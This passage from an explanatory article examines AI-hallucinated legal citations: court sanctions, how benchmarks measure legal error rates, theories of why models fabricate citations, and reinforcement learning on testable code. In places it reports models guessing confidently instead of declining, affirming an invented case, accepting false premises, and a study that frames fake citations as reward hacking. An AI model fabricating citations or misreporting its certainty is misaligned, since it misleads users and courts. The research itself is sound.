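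Courts can miss errors in a brief. In one entry, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas judge warned a man representing himself about AI but did not establish whether his brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking program, which found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations.

Oliver Roberts has proposed requiring American courts to report AI-related sanctions to their central administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). This would make the count of known cases more reliable but would still miss errors that nobody notices. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would be a better way to find those. The sample should include filings from before 2022, because without that comparison it's easy to blame AI for every mistake in a modern brief. Citation errors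 existed before chatbots did. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation discussed in a 2009 Puerto Rico case, and their checking agent found several errors in older briefs to state supreme courts.

### Sanctions, and whether they deter

Most people whose errors reach the database are not fined. Social Science Space found that about 28% of the 719 incidents led to warnings and 19% to fines. Even for American lawyers, Vaquill found that only 158 of 587 entries list a dollar amount. The median is $3,000, and the amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Some kind of professional sanction appears in 116 entries.

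The worst cases are much more expensive. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyers had to pay about $110,000 in total, and the court dismissed their clients' claims for good. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a federal court in Alabama suspended the lawyer from practising there for three months, removed him and his firm from the case and made them pay more than $47,000. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes both cases. Some judges prefer to educate. For example, one Florida order in Charlotin's database requires a lawyer to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience.

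Courts can respond to similar conduct very differently. When a creditor's lawyer made such errors before the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, the majority only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that Judge Hamilton dissented because he wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases. Courts are often more lenient with lawyers who are honest after the errors are found. The Fifth Circuit told Hersh that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

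Judges increasingly say that light penalties have failed. Liu and colleagues quote one court's view that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". In April 2025 a New York judge put the usual penalty at $1,500 to $5,000, but by the end of that year an Illinois court had ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500. Cases involving lawyers kept rising during this time. Sanctions may still have helped, because AI use was also growing and there might have been even more errors without them. The larger penalties may have contributed to the fall in 2026, but better tools could have had the same effect.

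Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case. One of them, William Panichi, was criticised in four cases within 30 days. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he may have filed some of the later documents before a court had criticised the first.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves might show whether sanctions are driving the fall. If they are, the number of cases involving lawyers should drop faster, because lawyers risk their licences and reputations. The threat of punishment can deter people without lawyers only if they know that a chatbot might invent a case. Macintosh Zheng notes that Ontario now makes parties certify that every case they cite is authentic, and he expects some to sign because they believe the invented cases are real.

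## Measuring how often a model gets the law wrong

Researchers measure how often a model makes legal errors by giving it a fixed set of legal tasks and checking what it writes, because court records can't show this rate. Researchers have to choose the task, define an error, pick a source to check answers against, decide whether to count citations or whole answers, and estimate how much of the result could be due to chance. Published error rates range from under 1% to over 90%, and these choices explain much of the spread. Most of the tests below used models without search tools, to find out what the models had learned in training.

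### Choosing the task

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, ran the first systematic test of how often language models get the law wrong. Its results are out of date, since the models are from 2023, but later papers still quote them. The researchers drew 5,000 cases at random from each of the three levels of the US federal courts. They wrote 14 kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what its central holding is, and ran more than 800,000 queries on four models. On questions with a recorded answer, OpenAI's GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88%. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first free ChatGPT, was wrong 69% of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

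The 58% is an average of very different numbers. The table shows how often GPT-4 was wrong on some of the tasks.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | Trial courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | Not asked |
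| What is its central holding? | At least 60% | At least 83% | At least 77% |

Some of these questions are poor tests. GPT-4 always identified Supreme Court cases as such because the question included the citation, and only Supreme Court decisions appear in *U.S. Reports*. Random guessing would score about 50% on whether a court affirmed or reversed. Every case in the existence test was real, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes, and GPT-3.5 came close. Llama 2, after seeing three sample questions and answers, denied that any of the cases existed.

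Across all tasks and models, errors were rarest for the Supreme Court and most common for trial courts, although the table shows the opposite pattern for GPT-4 when it was asked for citations. Dahl and colleagues also ranked Supreme Court cases by prominence, measured by how central each case is in the network of citations between cases. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply above roughly the 90th percentile. The models did best on cases from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest. Among the appeals courts, they did worst on the one in Washington, D.C., which is surprising because lawyers generally consider it the most influential.

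A random federal case is usually obscure, so these rates overstate how often a model errs in an ordinary brief, where it can choose better-known cases. To test this more realistic task, Liu and colleagues collected real filings that contained AI errors and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. They gave 92 such prompts to eight ChatGPT models, each of which had once been the default for free users. One prompt describes the finances of a woman who cannot afford court fees and asks for an objection, with relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation that she pay them.

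The models produced over 8,000 case citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's were false, far below the 69% for wrong answers in the earlier test, probably because it mostly cited landmark cases. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, still well below GPT-3.5's. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate even though it cited the most obscure cases, with a median of 105 later citations against more than 500 for GPT-3.5, so the newer models' habit of citing less familiar cases doesn't seem to explain the rise.

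Accuracy depends as much on which law a model is asked about as on the type of question. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three free models which article of a data protection law covers a given matter, such as sending data abroad. The models named the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the European Union's law, the GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of the time for Saudi Arabia's, where 60% to 77% of their answers gave a false article. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference, so the models' weakness was in Saudi law rather than Arabic. They also judged their own answers poorly, rating their confidence at 0.8 or more out of 1 for 91% of the false citations.

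Error rates vary by location even within the English-speaking world. LLRX describes an experiment in which Damian Curran and colleagues set the same legal problems in different cities. The error rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

### Deciding what counts as an error

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions by 15 models. Only 1.6% of the citations were to provisions that did not exist, but another 45.2% were to real provisions that did not support the claim. Anyone relying on the answers needs the combined error rate of 46.8%, not just the rate of fabrication. The models ranged from 23.1% correct for the weakest to 90.3% for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model.

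Checking only whether a cited source exists works especially badly for statutes. Ukraine's Civil Code has articles numbered up to 1308, so a model that picked a number in that range at random would nearly always name a real article. A case citation is much harder to guess, because the names, volume and page all have to match.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three models write 189 answers to essay questions. A law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 14.8% were false, compared with 66.9% of 441 mentions of precedents. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models have weaker knowledge of precedents than of statutes. That is probably right, but a mention counted as false only if its name or number matched no real source or its quotation contradicted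 the original, so mentioning a real but irrelevant statute did not count as an error.

The 6.57% for GPT-5.1 also uses a narrow definition of a false citation. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. They did not count altered quotations or misrepresented holdings, so the share of citations with any error was probably higher.

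*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a much broader definition of hallucination, under which tests should check whether the cited authority supports the exact claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the kind of source. A judge would care about the same things, but checking them takes far longer than looking up case numbers.

Researchers also have to decide how to score a model's refusal to answer. Dahl and colleagues did not count refusals as hallucinations. When they asked GPT-4 to quote from appeals court decisions, it gave a false quotation only 0.1% of the time. The rate rose to 64% when they added three sample questions with answers. Most likely, GPT-4 had been declining to answer until the samples prompted it to produce quotations. The 0.1% figure is accurate, but it would badly mislead a lawyer who wanted quotations.

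The researchers tested whether models would accept a false premise by asking about dissenting opinions by judges who had not dissented. GPT-4 accepted the premise for 69% of the Supreme Court cases, and Llama 2 for none. But Llama 2 often answered that the case or the judge did not exist, which the researchers recorded as correctly rejecting the premise.

Asking a model for citations can also raise its error rate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models that had been trained further after pretraining. A third of the questions had no correct citation, so any citation a model gave for them was false.

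Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) set one of the strictest tests in *LegalCiteBench*. They described a dispute from a real opinion and asked 21 models which cases the court had cited. A model got no credit for naming a relevant case that the judge had not cited. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored less than 7 out of 100, though most lawyers would also do badly at this from memory.

Chen and colleagues also report a "misleading answer rate," the share of a model's low-scoring answers that named a specific case instead of giving some form of "I don't know." The rate was above 94% for 20 of the models, which does not mean that 94% of their citations were fake.

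### Choosing the source of truth

Gaps in the reference database can inflate the measured error rate. When Ovcharov checked the 400 Ukrainian answers against the small index, built from about 33,000 decisions, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be false, depending on the model. With an index built ten weeks later from 58 million decisions, the figure was 0.1% to 1.1%.

The small index lacked whole areas of law. It omitted articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which deal with liability for customs offences, so an answer that cited all six scored zero. It also omitted war crimes provisions that Ukrainian prosecutors have relied on since 2022. The models seemed weak on family and employment law only because the index contained few citations to those codes.

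To check that size was the cause, Ovcharov simulated smaller indexes by randomly discarding records from the large one. If an article appears in *k* records and each record is kept with probability *p*, the article stays in the index with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Shrinking the large index to the size of the small one means keeping about one record in 650. An article that appears in 100 records then has about a 14% chance of staying in the index, while one that appears in 3,000 has about a 99% chance. This simple model predicted the scores from the small index to within 1.8 percentage points on average, without any information about which language model was more accurate.

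American databases have gaps too. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for 27,949 citations from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They could not find 2,854, about 10%, mostly because those citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. In the drafting experiment, the researchers therefore also checked citations in Westlaw. If they had used only CourtListener, real cases missing from it could have outnumbered GPT-5.1's false ones.

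For some questions, there is no database of answers. To test whether models knew a case's holding, Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, with a setting that makes the answers vary, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. If two answers contradict, at least one must be wrong. But the test misses mistakes that a model repeats, so the holdings row in the table is marked "at least".

The undercount can be large. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers by hand in Westlaw. The contradiction test had marked 185 as false, but the hand check found that only 42 of the 300 were right. The sample favoured answers that had passed the contradiction test, so it was not random.

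Using a model as the grader adds another source of error. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the answers in their tests. In one test, models had to identify a case from a description without names. A tiny version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 53 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42. The tiny model is unlikely to have remembered more cases, so the grader may have been too generous. The Colombian results are more convincing because three legal reviewers checked a sample of the citations and agreed with the model grader on 91% of the answers.

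### Counting citations or whole answers

Suppose a model writes two answers, one with nine correct citations and one with a single false citation. One citation in ten is false, but the average error rate per answer is 50%. The Ukrainian results show a smaller gap. With the large index, one of the 361 citations by Amazon's Nova Lite was flagged, or 0.3%. Ovcharov averaged over answers and got 1.1%, as expected if the flagged citation was the only one in its answer.

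A model can also lower its error rate by citing very little. In the basic version of the Japanese test, 34.7% of the citations by OpenAI's o3 were false, compared with 11.7% for GPT-4o. But o3 made 681 citations and GPT-4o only 103, so o3 had almost five times as many correct ones. The law faculty members who graded the essays gave o3 an average of 30 out of 100 and GPT-4o only 16. However, o3 also made about 11 false citations per answer, and someone would have had to find them all. The error rate alone doesn't show this trade-off, so a good report also gives the number of citations per document.

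### Allowing for chance

A different set of questions would have given a somewhat different error rate. Researchers often estimate how different with a method called the bootstrap. Ovcharov drew 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recalculated each model's score, and did this 5,000 times. If one model really is better than another, it should come out ahead in nearly all of these samples. None of the six pairs of models passed this test at the usual 95% level with either index. Claude Haiku had ranked first with the small index and Nova Pro with the large one, but either result could have come from the choice of questions.

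The evidence for a difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o is stronger. Liu and colleagues also used a bootstrap and report a *p*-value of 0.001, meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two models were equally accurate. They compared GPT-5.1 with the best earlier model, which somewhat exaggerates the gap but probably doesn't explain all of it.

Results from small samples need more caution. Alrajeh planned to collect 720 answers but got only 372 because of limits on free accounts. One set of questions asked which article of the Saudi law sets deadlines that are in fact set by separate regulations. The models invented an article in six of nine answers, which gives a standard 95% range of about 35% to 88%. The main finding, that the models were more accurate on the GDPR than on the Saudi law, is much more secure. Overall accuracy was 89% to 93% on the GDPR and 29% to 46% on the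 Saudi law, and the ranges for the two laws did not overlap for any model.

These methods account only for random error. Asking ten thousand questions about Ukrainian law and checking the answers against the small index would have given a very precise but wrong estimate.

### The risk in a brief with 20 citations

Even with a low error rate per citation, a document with many citations can be likely to contain a false one. If each citation has the same probability *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance for a brief with 20 citations is 1 − 0.9343^20, or about 74%. At GPT-4o's best rate of 1.23%, it is about 22%. To reduce it to 5%, a model would need an error rate of about 0.26% per citation.

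Errors are only approximately independent because they tend to cluster. A brief on an obscure point of local law is likely to have more false citations than one built on famous Supreme Court cases. One invented case can also lead to another, as when the fake *Varghese* opinion relied on a fake *Zicherman*. Clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer documents. In an extreme case where false citations always came in groups of five, a 6.57% rate would affect only about 26% of briefs with 20 citations. The true figure for GPT-5.1 is probably between 26% and 74% if only invented and misnamed cases count as errors, and including misquotations and misstated holdings would raise it.

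The error rate for a particular user may be quite different. People without lawyers often describe their problems in everyday language or start from a mistaken idea of the law, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that this could cause more errors. LLRX also warns that the tests lag behind the models. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of citations right in Colombia, which is encouraging for a model without search, but if the errors were spread evenly, a document with 20 citations would contain about two wrong ones.

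## Why language models invent citations

A language model can write a perfectly formatted citation to a case that does not exist, because the format of a citation is much easier to learn than its contents. The format appears an enormous number of times in pretraining data, but the contents are mostly arbitrary. *Fishman* starts on page 138 of volume 132, and a model can't infer those numbers from the fact that the case involves a scalded child, so it has to memorize them.

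### Filling in the pattern

Suppose a model has just written "*Fishman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.*, 132 F.3d". If this citation appeared often in its training data and the model stored it well, nearly all the probability for the next fragment goes to "138". For the invented *Varghese*, cited to 925 F.3d, no page number is right, so the probability spreads over many numbers. The one the model picks still looks as certain as the "138" in *Fishman*. Lawyers rarely write that they have forgotten a page number, so a model is unlikely to write that either.

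Academic references also combine a regular form with arbitrary content. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted false references by how closely they resembled real works. Outright fabrications made up 6.0%, "distant chimeras" loosely based on real work 4.7%, and near misses 31%. The remaining 58.3% were labelled "probable real", which suggests that some were genuine works the check failed to match. Most of the false references therefore seem to be distorted memories of real works. However, distant chimeras were much more common for two small GPT-5 models, at 29% and 37%.

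Some parts of a reference are harder for a model to reconstruct than others. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) had each model list about 12,000 references from memory, across 50 computer science topics, and checked each part of the references separately. Authors' names were the least accurate part for every model. This makes sense, because a paper's topic gives strong hints about its title but few about who wrote the paper.

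The fake *Zicherman* in Mata's brief, which shares its name with a real Supreme Court case, looks like a distorted memory too.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining can lead a model to make things up even if the training data contains no errors, so better data alone would not stop invented citations. Their argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a language model towards calibration because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match how often things occur.

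New text is full of small facts that were not in the training data, such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A calibrated model therefore has to assign some probability to unseen statements of this kind. The training data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so when the model generates text, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

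To estimate how much probability a model must leave, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. Likewise, the share of training facts that appear exactly once shows roughly how often new text will contain an unseen fact. With a probability of at least 99%, the following bound holds:

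*H* ≥ *M* − *C* − 300*F*/*P* − 7/√*n*

Here *H* is the rate at which the model generates false facts, and *n* is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact. *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in those documents, divided by *n*. *C* measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is zero when the model is perfectly calibrated. *F* is the number of true facts of the kind in question, and *P* is the number of plausible false ones.

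The last two terms are usually tiny. With 100 million documents and a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, they add up to 0.1 percentage points. If 20% of the facts appear once, a perfectly calibrated model has a hallucination rate of at least 19.9%. The proof assumes that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for facts like what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for facts that follow a rule, such as sums.

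### Telling valid statements from false ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to other kinds of error by linking writing to a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training data, and half are false ones drawn at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It classes a statement as valid if its own probability of writing that statement is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible false statements. Then:

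*G* ≥ 2*B* − *V*/*E* − *d*

*G* is the probability that the model writes a false statement, *B* is the share of the test it gets wrong, and *V* is the number of valid statements. *d* is another measure of poor calibration. It is the gap between how often the model and the training source produce statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*.

For example, suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data. One date is valid and 364 are false. If the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, the true date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore misclassifies every valid statement in the test and none of the false ones, so *B* is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so *d* is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%, which is almost exactly the chance that a random date is wrong.

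The link also applies to models that are badly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The question contained all the information needed, but models process text in fragments that often contain several letters. R1, a related model, answered correctly by first spelling out the word.

### Which explanation fits legal citations?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't fully explain the invented citations in *Mata*, though they mention the case's $5,000 fine on their first page. They expect most publications to appear many times in the training data, such as in other articles' references and on the authors' web pages, so they see "no inherent statistical necessity" to invent references. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy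 incentivizes hallucinations*, similarly note that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

Both causes probably apply to court decisions. Later opinions cite a landmark case thousands of times, so a model that gets it wrong has stored it badly. An obscure trial-court order may appear in the training data once, or never if it is behind a paywall, so the theorem about rare facts applies more directly. Dahl and colleagues found that three of four models made far fewer errors on the most prominent Supreme Court cases. This is consistent with either cause, since repetition also makes a case easier to store.

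### Are hallucinations inevitable?

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the right answer to every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could look up the answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible because a system that says "I don't know" fails to give the right answer but doesn't give a wrong one.

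Their lower bounds apply to calibrated models, so a developer can avoid them by giving up calibration, for example by training a model to decline when its memory is weak. But Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in the same mathematical setting, a model that produces any statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone does not fix this.

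The setting treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, but a new legal argument can follow logically from rules the model has learned. The result is therefore less discouraging for legal work than it sounds, even though every brief contains new sentences. Citations, however, have to be copied from somewhere. A brief never needs a new case name, so a system that could cite only from a list of real cases would lose nothing by the restriction.

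### Why guessing pays

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess that is 20% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.2, which is higher than the score for "I don't know". If a wrong answer scores −3 instead, the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2.

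With a penalty of *L* points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if more likely to be right than | Expected score of a 20% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, despite its much higher error rate. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, o4-mini would average −2.10 and GPT-5-mini −0.46, though a model that always declined would score zero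 and beat both.

In their 2026 paper, they also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and declined to answer if the two differed. This cut GPT-5's share of right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of 1 for each error, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the researchers stated the scoring rules in each question, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

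*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) correctly objects that a model never chooses between answering and declining, since it "simply computes the next token" (a token is a fragment of text). Training or instructions can still make a model more likely to decline, because "I don't know" also consists of tokens. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions under normal conditions. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

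It is less clear how much leaderboards contribute to the problem. The experiment shows which remedies a scoring rule favours, but not that scoring rules caused today's models to hallucinate. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming hallucination on the field's tests rather than on its own products. Their advice is still sensible, because a fake citation is much worse for a lawyer than no citation.

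Training on human ratings, which rewards the answers people prefer, is another possible cause. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this training can make hallucination worse by rewarding confident answers over "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces some errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) calls the overall effect "debated", which seems fair.

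### How models recognise names

To decline at the right moment, a model needs some internal sign that a memory is missing, and researchers have found such signs. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into distinct patterns. Some patterns appeared when the prompt contained a name the model could recall facts about, and others when it contained a name the model could not. By altering these patterns, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about known names, or invent details about unknown names when it would otherwise have refused. Patterns found in the pretrained model also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that later training repurposed an existing mechanism.

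This could explain some fake cases. China Southern is a real airline, and a familiar name in the title might lead a model to treat an invented case as known. Nobody has shown that this happened with *Varghese*.

Even when the warning sign is present, it can be too weak to stop the model from answering. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten small models that anyone can download. Just before each response began, it compared the model's strongest tendency to start answering with its strongest tendency to start declining. This comparison correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline 97.6% of the time. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the questions that had no answer.

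Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and those in later layers pushed against it, often too late to change the outcome. A simple program that read the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. The models therefore contained useful information that their answers did not reflect.

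Asking a model whether it is sure is a much less reliable way to get this information. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But the free models in Alrajeh's test were confident about most of their false citations, and ChatGPT said *Varghese* was real. Further training may be part of the reason. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

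### Why models accept false premises

If a question has a false premise, no answer in the expected form is true. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". The most likely continuation is a list of names, because writers who start a sentence this way rarely stop to say they don't know. Similarly, the expected answer to a question about how many months a bankruptcy adds to a deadline is a number. Schwartz's request to "show me specific holdings" assumed that such holdings existed.

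Recognising names may make the problem worse. Dahl and colleagues asked models about dissents that judges had never written. Because the judges and cases were real, a mechanism that checks whether a name is familiar would not have detected the false premise. This explanation is a guess, since the study did not examine the models' internals.

*The System Hallucination Scale* notes that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on human ratings could add to the problem. A user who wrongly believes that bankruptcy extends the deadline may rate a correct answer poorly. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably decline to answer questions with false premises. Neither greater size nor longer reasoning consistently helped.

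### How often recent models decline to answer

Some newer tests do penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. A model that answers few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it usually declines the rest.

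In the first results, from November 2025, the models with the most correct answers tended to guess when they lacked the answer. Artificial Analysis reported the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, for Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, but its hallucination rate across all six fields was 48%.

By the time OpenAI's GPT-5.5 joined the rankings in 2026, the lowest rate had fallen to 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. Even a model that combined these two results would have answered about 7 in every 100 questions wrong. Newer models have since come out, and the rates for law alone may differ because these figures cover all six fields.

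## How models are trained on code that can be run and tested

When writing code, a model can call a function that does not exist, much as ChatGPT cited *Varghese*. But the program stops when it reaches that line, and the error message includes the function's name. Developers use this kind of feedback in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines this method as training against signals that a computer can check automatically, such as software tests or the known answer to a maths problem, instead of human preferences.

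### One training step

Suppose the task is to write a function, a small piece of a program, that calculates the last day an air passenger can sue. The function takes the date of the accident and should return the same date two years later, or 28 February of that year if the accident happened on 29 February. The developer writes two tests. An accident on 27 August 2019, when the cart hit Mata's knee, should give 27 August 2021. An accident on 29 February 2020 should give 28 February 2022.

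The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each fragment partly at random. A computer then runs both tests on each attempt.

- Three attempts add 730 days to the date. They fail the August test by one day, because 2020 was a leap year.
- Three attempts add 2 to the year and leave the day and month alone. They pass the August test but crash on the other one, because 29 February 2022 does not exist.
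- Two attempts change the year and also handle 29 February. They pass both tests.

The two attempts that pass get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

The developer still has to turn these rewards into changes to the model. A common way is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task with each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it with its DeepSeekMath model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and later used it on a larger scale to train R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse it did than the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states the formula for rewards of 0 and 1:

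*A* = (*R* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *R* is the attempt's own reward. With two passes in eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages are therefore:

- for each pass, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- for each failure, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make fragments in passing attempts more likely and fragments in failing ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Two safeguards keep the changes small. One limits how much an update can gain by changing any fragment's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

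This way of learning is crude because every fragment in an attempt gets the same advantage. The attempts that crashed only on 29 February contain mostly correct code, but the update makes all of it less likely. The method works because the model makes a huge number of attempts, so lines that tend to appear in working programs become more likely overall.

The size of the advantage depends on how many attempts pass.

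| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | None passed | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | None failed |

If all attempts get the same reward, the advantage is zero. Tasks that are much too easy or too hard therefore provide little signal, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and developers need tasks that the model solves some of the time. A single success among eight attempts is reinforced most strongly, which is useful if the program is good and harmful if it passed by luck. Some versions of the standard deviation divide by seven instead of eight, which would change the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54.

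### How an agent fixes a bug

The reward of 0 contains no information about why an attempt failed. An agent gets more help, because it can read the error messages while it works. Suppose a law firm uses the version of the function that changes only the year, and it crashes for a client who was hurt on 29 February 2020. A coding agent might fix it like this:

1. The agent searches the firm's code for the function and reads it.
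2. It runs the function with the client's date and gets the same crash. The error message points to the faulty line and the cause, a day that is out of range for the month.
3. It edits the line to add 730 days instead. The crash disappears, and the function returns 28 February 2022, which is correct.
4. It runs all the tests. The August test now fails, because it expected 27 August 2021 and got 26 August.
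5. It goes back to changing the year, adds a special case for 29 February and runs the tests again. They all pass.

The agent's first repair was wrong, and an existing test caught the error in seconds. By contrast, when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, he got only more text from the same model.

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much detailed feedback helps a model fix its programs. In programming contests, the official judge runs each program on hidden tests and usually returns only a verdict or a score. Deng and colleagues trained a model, ARBITER, to run a program, look for an input that breaks it, and describe the fault. They then had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B attempt the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. It reached an expected 385 points with ARBITER's feedback, enough for a gold medal, but only 335 with the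 official judge's feedback alone, which was not enough. In both cases it could submit up to 50 programs per problem. Some of the improvement may come from ARBITER's own programming skill and extra computing, but knowing which input fails is clearly useful.

### One set of tests with three uses

The deadline tests determine the reward during training. A developer can run similar tests on the finished model and report the share it passes, and a programmer can run them on the model's code before using it. Training therefore improves something close to what the user wants, and the developer can measure the improvement with little effort.

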